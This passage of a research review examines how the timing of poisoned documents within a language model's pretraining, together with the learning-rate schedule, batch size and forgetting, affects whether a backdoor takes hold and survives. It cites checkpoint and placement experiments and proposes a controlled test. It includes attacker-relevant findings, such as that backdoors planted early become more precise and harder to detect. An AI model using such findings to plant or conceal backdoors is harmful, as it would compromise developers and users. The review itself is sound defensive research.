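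predicted curve = 1 − c^0.5 × t^m

The variable t is the share of training completed, from 0 to 1, and c is the rescaled weight at that point. A value of 1 means that the model has retained nothing in particular from that part of training, and lower values mean better retention. The researchers fixed one exponent at 0.5, a choice that has little effect on the curve's shape, and fit the other, m, to measured curves. If m were 5, t^m would be 0.03 halfway through training and 0.59 at the 90% mark, so early updates would count for much less than their weights suggest.

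They isolated this second factor with two 3.9-billion-parameter models. Both used the same dataset, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so they had the same weights c_i. One started from random values and the other from an already trained model. The curve for the model that started out trained followed the weights closely throughout, because its internal workings changed little during the run. The randomly initialized model's curve followed them only near the end, when its internal workings were also changing little.

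To predict m for larger models, the researchers fitted a rule to models of 111 million parameters, using the timescale and the number of tokens per parameter. The predicted shapes had a correlation of about 98% with the measured ones for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. But the method predicts only where the curve dips, not how deeply. The measured depth was also unreliable for comparing schedules. Placing code in the last tenth under the schedule that ended at 10% of the peak gave better results than many placements under decay to zero, even where those placements were at lower points on the curve. A developer can therefore use the method to predict which part of a planned run will leave the strongest traces, but not which of two runs would be more vulnerable.

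### Llama 3, OLMo 2 and a continued run

The curve may explain an odd result from Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company added the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH, while annealing its models. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta took this as a sign that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need such examples.

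Bergsma and colleagues point to the learning rate instead. The 405-billion-parameter model annealed over its last 40 million tokens, or about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch, while its learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The rate at the start of annealing was 1% of the model's peak of 0.00008, so all the steps together could move the weights by no more than about a fiftieth as much as a single step at the peak. The model could hardly have learned anything from the text in this phase, whether it was mathematics or poisoned data.

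Both explanations could be partly right. Meta's description of the benchmark test does not include its length or learning rate, and the company kept benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for the released models. The learning-rate explanation therefore assumes that the test used the same short anneal as the final recipe. Repeating the test with a longer anneal would show which explanation matters more.

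OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model trained on its high-quality mix for the last 5.7% of the run, which coincides with a narrow dip in the predicted curve. The prediction fits the 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra less well. Its predicted curve climbs quickly while the model is still training on extra mathematics and code, so some of that data may have come too late. Nobody retrained either model with the data at a different point in training, so these cases show only that the predictions are consistent with recipes that worked.

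A stronger test used a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell to zero. The researchers raised the learning rate again and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, including a block of 1.3 billion from a mixture rich in mathematics. They placed this block either at the very end or from about 60% of the way through the added training, where the curve was low. The earlier placement gave a lower loss on unseen mathematical text at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, as one would expect when the block made up 0.14% of the model's training tokens.

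The same experiment shows that a model can retain a text without learning something general from it. The highest of the three rates produced the deepest dip, so the model remembered its training text best, but it did worse on new mathematical text than it had before the extra training. A backdoor has to work on prompts that were not in the poisoned documents, so a low loss on those documents would not prove that the attack had succeeded.

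How strongly the last documents affect a model depends on how far the learning rate falls. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues tested finished 610-million-parameter models on the batches they had been trained on. Models whose learning rate had stayed constant, or had fallen only to 10% of its peak, fitted the final batches much more closely than earlier ones. A model whose rate had fallen to zero fitted batches from slightly before the end best.

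Some developers now avoid a low learning rate late in training. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models with 6 and 20 billion parameters that train at a constant rate after warm-up. The rate stays constant even in the final stage, which uses the best data, so that this data keeps its full influence. Any poisoned document in that stage would also cause full-sized updates, with little training afterward to weaken its effect.

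### Single documents in a real mid-training stage

The placement tests moved billions of tokens at once. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model retains from seeing a document once. They repeated the mid-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, they inserted one document chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

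They measured how much more the model's average log-probability per token rose for the inserted document than for its partner. This comparison is needed because training on so many other papers also made the model better at papers it had never seen. That general gain was 0.042, while one exposure to a particular paper added only 0.023.

Across the documents that were new to the model, one exposure had added 0.022 by the end of the stage, making each token about 2% more probable. Over the first 90% of the stage, later documents had only a slightly larger effect on the finished model than earlier ones, so at first sight the model seems to have forgotten nothing.

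Copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps show that it had forgotten a great deal. Documents inserted before step 4,000 had an effect of 0.084 when first measured, and 21% of that remained at the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 started at only 0.022 but kept 82%, so both groups ended with an effect of about 0.018. Under this schedule, greater forgetting almost cancelled out the early documents' larger initial effect. The first measurement came about 500 steps after exposure on average, so the true initial effects were higher and the surviving shares lower than these figures.

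A lower learning rate weakened learning less than proportionally, as in the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues. The late group's average learning rate was roughly a tenth of the early group's, but the initial effect was about a quarter as large. An attacker whose documents landed late in this stage would have lost little from the low rate and gained little from the timing. The cancellation depends on the schedule, so Banaei and colleagues warn against assuming it elsewhere.

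Repetition had a much larger effect than timing. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 for one to 0.73 for 32, with no sign of a threshold. The log-probability of a text can evidently rise steadily with each exposure, even though visible behaviour, such as a response to a trigger, appears only after many exposures.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, found a stronger dependence on the learning rate when they tested whether a model could produce the right answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer web searches with the code of the correct page, chosen from 201 million. Each pairing of a search with a page is an isolated fact, like the link between a trigger and a response. For pairs that appeared once, they compared two versions of a training round with the same examples in the same order.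 The amount of later training, measured by the sum of the later learning rates, was almost identical. When the exposure came at 79% of the peak rate, the share of searches for which the model ranked the right page first rose by 6.2 percentage points. It rose by 0.3 points at 35% of the peak and barely rose at 20% or less.

This looks like the opposite of the OLMo 2 result, in which a low learning rate did less harm than expected. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. A small update always changes a probability a little, but it ranks the right page first only if it moves that page above all the others. A backdoor that requires a particular response is more like the ranking case, so exposures in the last steps of a decay to zero could have almost no effect unless the model was already close to producing that response.

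Xu and colleagues also used no weight decay, so the model's forgetting must have come from later updates interfering with earlier ones. A pair typically remained among the model's top ten answers until the learning rates of the later steps summed to about 0.29. At a sum of 0.42, the model had half forgotten the pair. A weight decay of 0.1 would have shrunk an update by only 4% over that much training. Interference therefore caused far more forgetting of isolated facts in this model than ordinary weight decay would have, and the weights c_i alone would greatly overstate what remains.

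### Why a rare trigger may fade differently

Later training data reinforces what a model learned about mathematics but not the link it learned between a rare trigger and a response, so the model may forget the two at different rates.

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, describe this with a simple model in which each pattern has its own strength. A pattern appears at any given step with probability p. Each appearance closes a share η of the gap to full strength, and every step then removes a share d of whatever strength there is. In the long run, the average strength settles at

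(1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp)

of its full value. Common patterns stay close to full strength, because the model relearns them faster than it forgets them. For rare patterns, the strength is roughly proportional to how often they appear.

In the model, the strength of a rare pattern depends on its total number of appearances while a run is short enough for little forgetting to build up. In a much longer run, it depends on the pattern's frequency, so a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes less effective as the run grows. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the figure of 250 documents to the largest models. However, the formula assumes that patterns do not affect one another, and Gao and colleagues tested their ideas only on simple simulated memories and a small network.

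Some results from Octen-WebGR are consistent with better retention of data seen late in training. In one round of training, Xu and colleagues compared search-page pairs from the final decay with pairs from earlier in the round. Among randomly drawn pairs, the model ranked the right page first for 45.3% of the late ones and 30.0% of the earlier ones. When they drew pairs in proportion to how often people made each search, the difference shrank to 1.8 points, within the range of chance. Popular searches come up more often in training, which probably makes the timing of any one exposure less important. If so, late placement would help an attacker most when the poison is rare and nothing else in the data resembles it. But the next round, which had a longer decay, showed no difference, so the advantage is not reliable.

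On the other hand, rarity may protect a trigger. If clean text never contains the phrase, training on that text produces no gradient for the weights that respond only to the phrase. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a related situation in a small linear network, where certain features are active in one dataset but absent from the data before and after it. A real trigger is unlikely to be so well separated, because the model needs general-purpose layers to turn the phrase into a response, and every later batch changes those layers. Weight decay also shrinks the weights that recognise the phrase, whether or not the phrase appears.

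A trigger may thus suffer less interference than ordinary text but also get less reinforcement. Theory alone does not show which effect is stronger, so researchers have to test this by planting a backdoor and then continuing training on clean text. Bergsma and colleagues tested mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, but did not examine whether facts, instructions or reasoning follow different curves.

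They do suggest that developers could use the curve defensively, by placing biased or otherwise undesirable data away from its low point. A developer who has to include a source that is hard to inspect could schedule it early in pretraining, away from the start of the decay. This takes no extra compute, but nobody has yet shown that it weakens a backdoor.

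## Whether curated data works best during learning-rate decay

Developers usually introduce their best data around when they lower the learning rate. These changes partly work against each other because the lower rate makes the model take smaller steps when training on that data. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that varied both found that curated data helped most late in training if the learning rate stayed high for most of it. These experiments used billions of curated tokens, so only some of their conclusions apply to a few hundred poisoned documents.

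### Sorting the data by quality

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025, *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of web text in different orders. A small classifier had scored each document's quality by its resemblance to instruction data and popular explanatory posts on Reddit. Some runs used a random order, and others went from the lowest-scoring text to the highest.

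The researchers combined these orders with three learning-rate schedules. After warm-up, the rate either stayed at its peak of 0.003, fell along a cosine curve to 0.00001, or stayed at its peak and then decayed to 0.00001 over roughly the last fifth of the run. The table shows the finished models' average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
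| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | +1.57 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |

At a constant learning rate, putting the best text last raised the score by 1.57 points, and putting it first lowered it by 2.01. Under warmup-stable-decay, the gain disappeared. But the decay itself raised the score more than the ordering had, from 47.80 to 50.56 for randomly ordered data. This agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that decaying to zero works best for evenly mixed data. So decay "wastes" good data only in the sense that the model could have learned more from the same data at a higher rate.

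The sorted runs trained on their best text in very small steps. In the warmup-stable-decay runs, the learning rate had fallen to half its peak a quarter of the way through the decay and averaged a third of the peak over the whole decay. Over the same part of the run, the cosine schedule averaged about 3% of the peak.

Benchmark scores are a noisy measure of such effects. Under the cosine schedule, sorting the data raised the average score but also raised the loss on high-quality text, which should have fallen if the model had learned more from that text. The loss measurements are more regular. When Luo and colleagues varied the length of the decay from zero to 37% of the run, and the final learning rate from the full peak to 0.3% of it, the advantage of sorting shrank as the decay became longer or ended at a lower rate. However, they measured this loss on documents with the highest quality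 scores, which resemble the text the sorted models saw last, so part of the advantage may come from recency.

### Milder decay and averaged weights

Luo and colleagues tested two ways of keeping the steps larger, one of which was to reduce the learning rate less. The best final rate was about a third of the peak with sorted data, compared with close to zero with random order.

The other was to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last six saved copies of the model. Averaging reduces noise much as decay does, because random errors in the copies partly cancel. This scored 50.95 with sorted data and 49.94 with random order, compared with 50.56 for the best conventional run. *WSM*, a paper on merging model copies instead of decaying the rate, reports a similar advantage over warmup-stable-decay when the final data is high-quality.

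Averaging weakens the effect of late data, though. An update made before the first of the six saved copies is in all of them, but one made between the last two is only in the last copy, so a simple average, which scored almost the same at 50.94, keeps only a sixth of it. A poisoned document near the end of training would cause a full-sized update, but most of that update would be missing from the finished model.

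Luo and colleagues also imitated mid-training by training on 29 billion tokens of web text that had not been filtered by a quality classifier, then on 5 billion tokens of filtered text. The conventional run, which used random order in both phases and decayed the learning rate in the second, scored 47.49. With a constant learning rate and averaged weights, sorting each phase separately raised the score to 48.69. Sorting only the second phase gave 47.45, no better than the conventional run. The largest gain in this setting, 1.68 points, came from combining sorted data, a milder decay and weight averaging.

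Much of the benefit of sorting thus came from the order of the poorer text. The researchers suggest that seeing the worst text first gives the model time to forget harmful documents that slipped through the filters. They did not test this, but Bergsma and colleagues proposed a similar defence, placing undesirable data where the model retains it least. Sorting by quality would apply this defence only to documents that the classifier scores badly. A fluent poisoned document might score well, and sorting would then move it towards the end.

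### A richer mix in the last tenth

Most developers change the data mix late in training instead of sorting every document. In their work on Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues tested whether the effect of this change depends on the learning-rate schedule. They compared four runs, two with a cosine schedule and two with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. One run of each pair used a larger share of curated text in the last 10% of training, which was also when the learning rate decayed in the warmup-stable-decay runs.

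The best average score on six benchmarks, 38.10, came from combining curated text with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. With a cosine schedule, adding the same curated text slightly lowered the score. Li and colleagues conjecture that a model needs time to adapt when its data changes, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this.

The learning rates make this plausible. If both schedules ended at 10% of the peak, as in the team's other comparison of schedules, the cosine rate would have been at most 12% of the peak throughout the curated stretch, while the warmup-stable-decay rate would have started that stretch at the full peak. But each combination was run only once, so a slight loss under the cosine schedule could also be chance. The report also does not give the size of the models in this test.

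The schedule alone seems to matter less. Li and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens with cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules, and all three versions ended with almost the same loss.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a much larger effect when they saved mathematical text for the end of training. A model whose learning rate decayed over the whole run would have needed about 28 times as much of that text to do as well as one whose rate decayed over only the last 10%. Such a factor can correspond to a fairly small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as developers add data.

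### When the decay should begin

The most systematic evidence comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026), which covers more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. The researchers then trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematics. For each percentage, they kept the amount of mathematics fixed and varied when it appeared and when the learning rate began to fall.

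The table shows results for the smallest share of mathematics, 2.1 billion tokens. When the learning rate decays, it falls linearly to 2% of its peak. The third column gives the average learning rate while the model trained on the mathematical text, calculated from the schedules.

| Placement of mathematics | Learning rate | Average rate for mathematics | Final loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
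| All in the last 10% | Falls throughout | 7% of peak | 1.679 |
| Spread over the last 50% | Falls throughout | 27% | 1.611 |
| All in the last 10% | Constant | 100% | 1.542 |
| All in the last 10% | Falls from when the mathematics begins | 51% | 1.539 |
| All in the last 10% | Falls over the last 4% | 80% | 1.516 |

Spreading the mathematics out helps when the rate falls throughout, because each mathematical document then gets a step almost four times as large on average. With a constant rate, spreading it out does worse. A high rate is not enough by itself, since the constant schedule has the highest average rate in the table but does worse than the schedule with a short final decay.

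The researchers varied when the decay started in 19 settings. These included a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Python code in place of mathematics. In every setting, the best decay they tried began well after they introduced the curated data and covered the last 10% to 40% of training on that data.

To explain these results, the researchers use a simplified model with three groups of features: those in both kinds of data, those only in web text and those only in mathematics. The loss for each feature grows with the square of its distance from the ideal value. For the features found only in mathematics, the central quantity is

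R(s) = ∫ₛᵀ η(t) γ(t) dt

where η(t) is the learning rate at time t, γ(t) is the share of mathematics in the batch and T is the end of training. R(s) is thus the total learning rate that mathematics still receives after time s. Leaving out constant factors, a feature of strength λ contributes two terms to the final loss:

e^(−2λR(0)) + ∫₀ᵀ η(s)² e^(−2λR(s)) ds

The first term is what the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise. Every training step adds noise proportional to the square of the learning rate, and later training on mathematics removes some of that noise.

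At a constant learning rate, R(0) is the same wherever the mathematics data appears, so the data's timing affects only the noise. Saving the data for the end is best in this case because all of it can then remove some of the noise from earlier steps. When the learning rate decays, moving some of the data earlier increases R(0), so the model learns more, but less data is left to remove the noise that builds up afterwards.

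If the rate falls throughout a long enough run, the best data schedule in this model has three stages: web text alone, then a mixture, then mathematics alone. In the middle stage, the share of mathematics is proportional to

η(t)^(−2(b−1)/(b+1))

where b is greater than 1 and depends on how strength is distributed among the features. If b were 2, halving the learning rate would raise the share of mathematics by about 59%.

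The researchers also fix the data schedule and ask when the learning rate should start to decay. They prove, under further assumptions, that if mathematics is a small part of a long run, the decay should begin after the mathematics does. Keeping the rate high at first lets the model learn the new features and reduces the noise accumulated in those features. A short decay then limits the noise from the last steps.

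### Changing the batch size

In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar recipe by changing the batch size. A larger batch averages the gradient over more text, which reduces noise much as a lower learning rate does. A smaller batch allows more steps on the same amount of text, but each step is noisier.

Their theory concerns linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a set of features. Good and poor data teach the same relationship, but the answers in the poor data contain more random error. The learning rate η is constant. After training for time t, the model's avoidable error is roughly

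t^(−s) + η ∫₀ᵗ K(t − τ) σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ

The first term is what remains to be learned, and it shrinks faster when s is larger. The second term is accumulated noise, where σ²(τ) is the random error in the data at time τ and b(τ) is the batch size. K(u) = (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)) is the share of the noise that remains after time u, and β describes how quickly the features decline in strength.

If the batch size is constant, clean data works best at the end of training, because recent noise has had the least time to fade. If developers can also change the batch size, the best schedule depends on the main obstacle. When s is greater than 1 − 1/β, that obstacle is noise, and the timing of the clean data makes no difference as long as the batches shrink in proportion to its lower noise. When s is smaller, the main obstacle is learning, and the best schedule uses the smallest possible batches, first on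 poor data and then on clean data, enlarging them only near the end.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a method for mid-training. The developer cuts the batch size when the curated data begins, keeps it low for a while and then raises it. The language-model tests also ended with a learning-rate decay. The first test used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters that had already trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. After training on 108 billion tokens of curated data, the model averaged 51.46 on 14 benchmarks with this method, compared with 49.76 with warmup-stable-decay and 48.48 with a cosine schedule.

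The recipe also worked on public data, with two models trained on 300 billion tokens of web text and then 30 billion of mathematics and code. For a model of the same 15-billion-parameter design, it raised the average score from 23.44, the best of any conventional schedule, to 28.69. For a 600-million-parameter model, it raised the average from 15.22 to 18.49.

A further comparison suggests that the benefit of cutting the batch size and then raising it depends on the data. On curated text, this schedule scored 49.07, compared with 47.71 for raising the batch size from the start. On ordinary pretraining text, it scored slightly worse, 33.24 against 33.79. Extra steps alone do not explain the gain on curated text, because a run that kept batches small throughout took the most steps and scored only 46.94.

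### Which conclusions apply to poison

None of these researchers planted poisoned documents, and they measured only average loss and benchmark scores, which would not reveal a backdoor. The smallest block of mathematics in the October experiments, about 1 billion tokens, was roughly 2,400 times as large as the poison in the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues.

The best positions for curated data are therefore not necessarily the best positions for poison. In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, clean data belongs at the end of a run with constant batch size because it adds less noise there. Poor data carries the same signal as clean data, but less reliably. This argument for late placement does not apply to a backdoor, because the rest of the data contains no signal for it.

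The theory in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* is closer to the poisoning case, because a trigger resembles a feature that appears in only one kind of data. How much the model learns about such a feature depends on the sum of the learning rates at each exposure, so two exposures at the same rate have the same effect, however far apart they are. But the theory assumes that web text only adds random noise to what the model has learned about the feature, which leaves out most of the forgetting that could make late poison more effective than early poison. It also predicts gradual learning, while backdoors tend to appear abruptly.

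Repeated documents may be an exception to the rule that a low learning rate weakens the effect of late data. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes training runs that repeated high-quality data different numbers of times under different learning-rate schedules. The loss on new text started to rise after fewer repetitions when the decay began earlier, and after the most repetitions when the rate stayed constant. The researchers suggest that a model fits repeated text more closely at a low rate and memorises its details. If so, a poisoned document repeated during the decay could affect the model more than expected at such a low rate. This explanation is untested, and memorising a document is not enough to create a backdoor.

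I expect the effect of late poison, like that of late curated data, to depend on the learning rate at which the model trains on it, because the rate scales the whole update from a batch, whatever its documents contain. Evidence that late poison works well at a constant rate would therefore not show that it works well at the end of a decay to zero. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the fine-tuning results for GPT-3.5 suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed rises more slowly than the learning rate falls.

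The methods that help a model learn more from curated data could also help it learn from poison in that data. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, and a smaller batch gives each document more influence on its step. In the main test by Zhu and colleagues, batches early in mid-training were an eighth the size of those in the conventional runs, so each document made up eight times as much of its batch. Developers who adopt such a recipe for its benchmark gains have more reason to check where every source in the mix came from.

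## Backdoors planted at three points in one pretraining run

Experiments with curated data give only indirect evidence of where poison would work best. The most direct test with actual poison is in the appendices of the constant-count study, where Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor in copies of one model taken from early, middle and late pretraining. All three copies learned it from about the same amount of poison. But the researchers measured success immediately after poisoning, so the test doesn't show how much of an early backdoor would have remained at the end of training.

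### The same poison at three checkpoints

The test used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout its training. Souly and colleagues also had the saved state of the optimizer, the running averages AdamW uses to compute its next step, so they could resume training from any checkpoint almost exactly as the original run had continued. They chose the checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 out of 143,000, and trained each on up to ten batches in which every sequence was poisoned.

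The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests only becomes visible once a developer has trained the model to refuse them.

In one version of the test, all three copies trained at the learning rate the original run had reached by step 142,000, so only the state of the model could explain a difference between them. All three reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, in three repeats each. In the other version, each copy trained at the learning rate the original run had used at the step the copy came from. The number of batches was roughly the same, though the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

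The paper does not give the learning rates, but they can be calculated from EleutherAI's settings for this model, which specify a short warm-up to a peak of 0.00012, then a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. The table's last column adds up the learning rates of all remaining steps, as a rough measure of how much training remained.

| Checkpoint | Tokens seen | Original learning rate | Share of peak | Steps left | Sum of later learning rates |
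|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 73 billion | 0.000106 | 88% | 108,000 | 5.5 |
| 71,000 | 149 billion | 0.000067 | 56% | 72,000 | 2.3 |
| 142,000 | 298 billion | 0.000012 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.012 |

The late copy had thus trained on four times as many tokens as the early one, though some of these were repeats. According to *Pythia* (2023), the version used here, which was trained on deduplicated text, starts a second pass through its data after 207 billion tokens. The late copy had therefore seen closer to three times as much distinct text.

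The result rules out a large net effect of the model's state in either direction. A nearly finished model might have learned the new behaviour more slowly because its weights had settled, or faster because it was already better at German. If either effect exists, it was too small to change the count by more than about one batch, or the two cancelled out.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

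attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but its formula matches the experiment only if β counts fully poisoned batches. With β counted that way, the formula gives a success rate of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. It has no term for how much clean text the model had already trained on.

### Why the learning rate made so little difference

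The original learning rate at step 35,000 was about nine times the rate at step 142,000, yet the early copy needed about four batches at either rate. The learning rate mattered more in the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning experiment, where a rate sixteen times lower required 4.5 times as many poisoned examples. If Pythia had followed the same pattern, the early copy would have needed about a third as many batches at its original rate as at the lower one, which is only one or two.

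The way AdamW averages gradients may be part of the explanation. With the usual setting, each new gradient gets 10% of the weight in the running average, so poison contributes 10% of the average after one fully poisoned batch and 34% after four. This delay is the same at every checkpoint and learning rate, so it could set a minimum number of batches that a higher rate cannot reduce by much. The higher rate also makes each step larger in every direction, including unhelpful ones, which would fit the noisier results at step 35,000, but nobody has tested either explanation.

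The comparison covers only learning rates down to 10% of the peak, because Pythia's schedule goes no lower. Under a linear decay to zero, the rate at step 142,000 would have been about 0.7% of the peak, 14 times lower than the lowest rate tested. Four batches might well not be enough at that rate. The result therefore applies to the end of an older cosine schedule and to the early and middle parts of a modern decay to zero, but not to its last steps.

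### Success straight after poisoning

The three-checkpoint test measured how much each copy learned from the poison, but not how much of that would have lasted. The backdoor planted at step 35,000 would have had to survive 108,000 more steps, three quarters of the run, to reach a finished model. The researchers continued training only the copy from step 142,000, which had 1,000 steps left, and its backdoor weakened slowly.

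In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model had half forgotten an isolated fact once the later learning rates summed to 0.42. The rates after the late Pythia backdoor was planted summed to only 0.012, about 3% of that amount, while those after the early one would have summed to 5.5, or 13 times Xu and colleagues' figure. The two models and tasks differ too much for a forecast, but we can clearly infer little from the slow weakening of the late backdoor about what would have happened to the early one.

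Measuring attack success right after poisoning can also understate a backdoor's effect. Hu and colleagues tested their command-line agents after every stage of training. For one of their two poison designs, the attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 1.1% after pretraining to 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. A model that has not yet learned the agent's task may have few chances to show the backdoor. This is less of a concern for the Pythia test, because switching to German requires no such skill.

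Early poisoning may help an attacker in one way, by making the backdoor harder to notice. Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to these too, but it behaved normally on text with no such phrase. Clean training from step 142,000 quickly corrected this, so the backdoor became more precise as it weakened. A tester who tries unusual phrases at random is more likely to find an imprecise backdoor than a precise one. After five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, the model's scores on eight ordinary benchmarks differed from those of the clean model by at most one percentage point.

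### Solid batches and scattered documents

Each Pythia batch contained 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,100 sequences and 8.4 million tokens, 20 times as many tokens as in the 250-document attack. All of it arrived in four consecutive gradient steps, whereas 250 scattered documents affect up to 250 steps, each with mostly clean text.

Another set of experiments shows how much this packing matters. Starting from step 71,000, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned sequences in the poisoned batches (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches came up (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

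At a given density, putting clean batches between the poisoned ones made no visible difference to the number of poisoned sequences the model needed. When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned sequences in total and only slightly fewer poisoned batches.

If success depended only on the number of poisoned sequences, raising the density from 10% to 50% would cut the number of batches needed to a fifth. If it depended only on the number of poisoned gradient steps, the same change would require the same number of batches and five times as many poisoned sequences. The results are closer to the second pattern, and the researchers base their hypothesis about gradient steps on this.

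This is plausible because hundreds of examples of the same behaviour push the weights in much the same direction, so once they dominate a batch's average gradient, adding more of them has little effect. Training also computes each new gradient from the updated weights, so the second of two small steps can correct the first, which isn't possible in a single step with twice the data.

Most of the 4,100 sequences in the three-checkpoint test were therefore probably redundant, so the figure does not show how much poison a pretraining attack requires. More seriously, packing may hide an effect of timing. In a fully poisoned batch, the gradient comes entirely from poison, and the model may learn the backdoor quickly at almost any learning rate. When one document in a thousand is poisoned, its contribution to each step is small and has to build up over many steps against noise from clean text, so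 a low learning rate could matter much more. All the density experiments started from step 71,000, so they do not show whether scattered documents work equally well at an early and a late checkpoint.

Most mid-training stages have too many steps for packing to be a realistic concern, but the anneal of the largest Llama 3 model had only three. If the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, 250 documents there would count as only three steps of exposure, in addition to the effect of the tiny learning rate.

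### Poison that arrives throughout the run

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, came close to a direct comparison of placements. They trained models on DNA sequences instead of text, and wrote software that can insert poisoned samples either at even intervals or increasingly often towards the end. Under the end-weighted schedule for their 100-million-parameter model, the number of poisoned samples inserted by a given point is

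P(f) = N × f²

where f is the share of training completed and N is the total number of poisoned samples. A quarter of the poison arrives in the first half of training, and 19% in the last tenth. The advantage of such a schedule is that the researchers can test saved copies from a single run and get a result for many different doses.

They saved a copy every 1,000 steps. The counts in the table follow from the formula and the published percentages.

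| Step, out of 10,000 | Poisoned samples so far | Share of all samples so far | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,000 | 0.35% | No detectable effect |
| 2,000 | About 4,000 | 0.69% | 54% |
| 3,000 | About 9,000 | 1.04% | 96% |
| 4,000 | About 16,000 | 1.39% | 100% |

The sharp rise resembles the one in language models, but the number of samples is far higher than 250. Koilakos and colleagues warn that their thresholds probably favour the attacker, because recent poison has had little clean training to dilute it. They expect that an even or front-loaded schedule might require more poison. This caveat applies to every row of the table, since at any point in training, half of the poison seen so far had arrived in the most recent 29% of steps.

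The published success curves cover only schedules weighted towards the end, so they don't show how large the advantage is. The curve also provides little evidence about the end of training, because the backdoor was almost fully in place at step 3,000, when the model had received only 9% of the poison and the learning rate was still at about 82% of its peak. The number of poisoned samples, their share of the data and the amount of training all increased together, and a single run cannot separate their effects. A simple next step would be to run the even schedule, which the experiment's software already supports, with the same total number of samples.

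*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, from September 2026, looks at a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on text with poison mixed in throughout, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. If a is 1, twice as much poison does twice the damage, and if a is 2, it does four times the damage. Both C and a drifted during training, so the same share of poison does a different amount of damage depending on when the researchers measure it.

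This drift does not show that late documents are more harmful, because a model tested later has also trained on more poison. The paper's theory does separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, at least in a simplified description of late training, where the influence of poison from before a given checkpoint fades as training continues and the influence of later poison builds up. The researchers present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. Damage to clean text is also a poor guide to backdoors, which are designed to leave the model's behavior on clean text unchanged.

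### The missing experiment

To find out whether poisoning a model late in training takes fewer documents, researchers would have to plant equal numbers of poisoned documents at the peak learning rate and during the decay, then test both models at the end of the same run. No published study appears to have done this.

The from-scratch runs of Souly and colleagues allow a weak version of the comparison. Models trained on 500 poisoned documents had seen any given number of them about twice as early in training as models trained on 250, yet attack success was largely the same at equal counts, more consistently in the larger models. If poisoned documents in the second half of training had several times the effect of those in the first, success rates would probably have differed. But greater forgetting of the early documents could have offset a greater effect of the late ones, and neither group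 of models received its poison only in the last stage.

A proper test could use a warmup-stable-decay schedule in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last fifth of the run. One group of models would see the poisoned documents during the decay, and the other would see them during an equally long stretch at the peak rate. Both groups should train on the same clean text in the same order. Each batch should contain at most one poisoned document, and the average gap between poisoned documents should be the same in both groups, so that packing cannot affect the result.

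The researchers would also need to test several document counts. A comparison at 50 or 1,000 documents might show no difference because both attacks fail or both succeed. The useful result is how many documents each placement needs to reach the same success rate.

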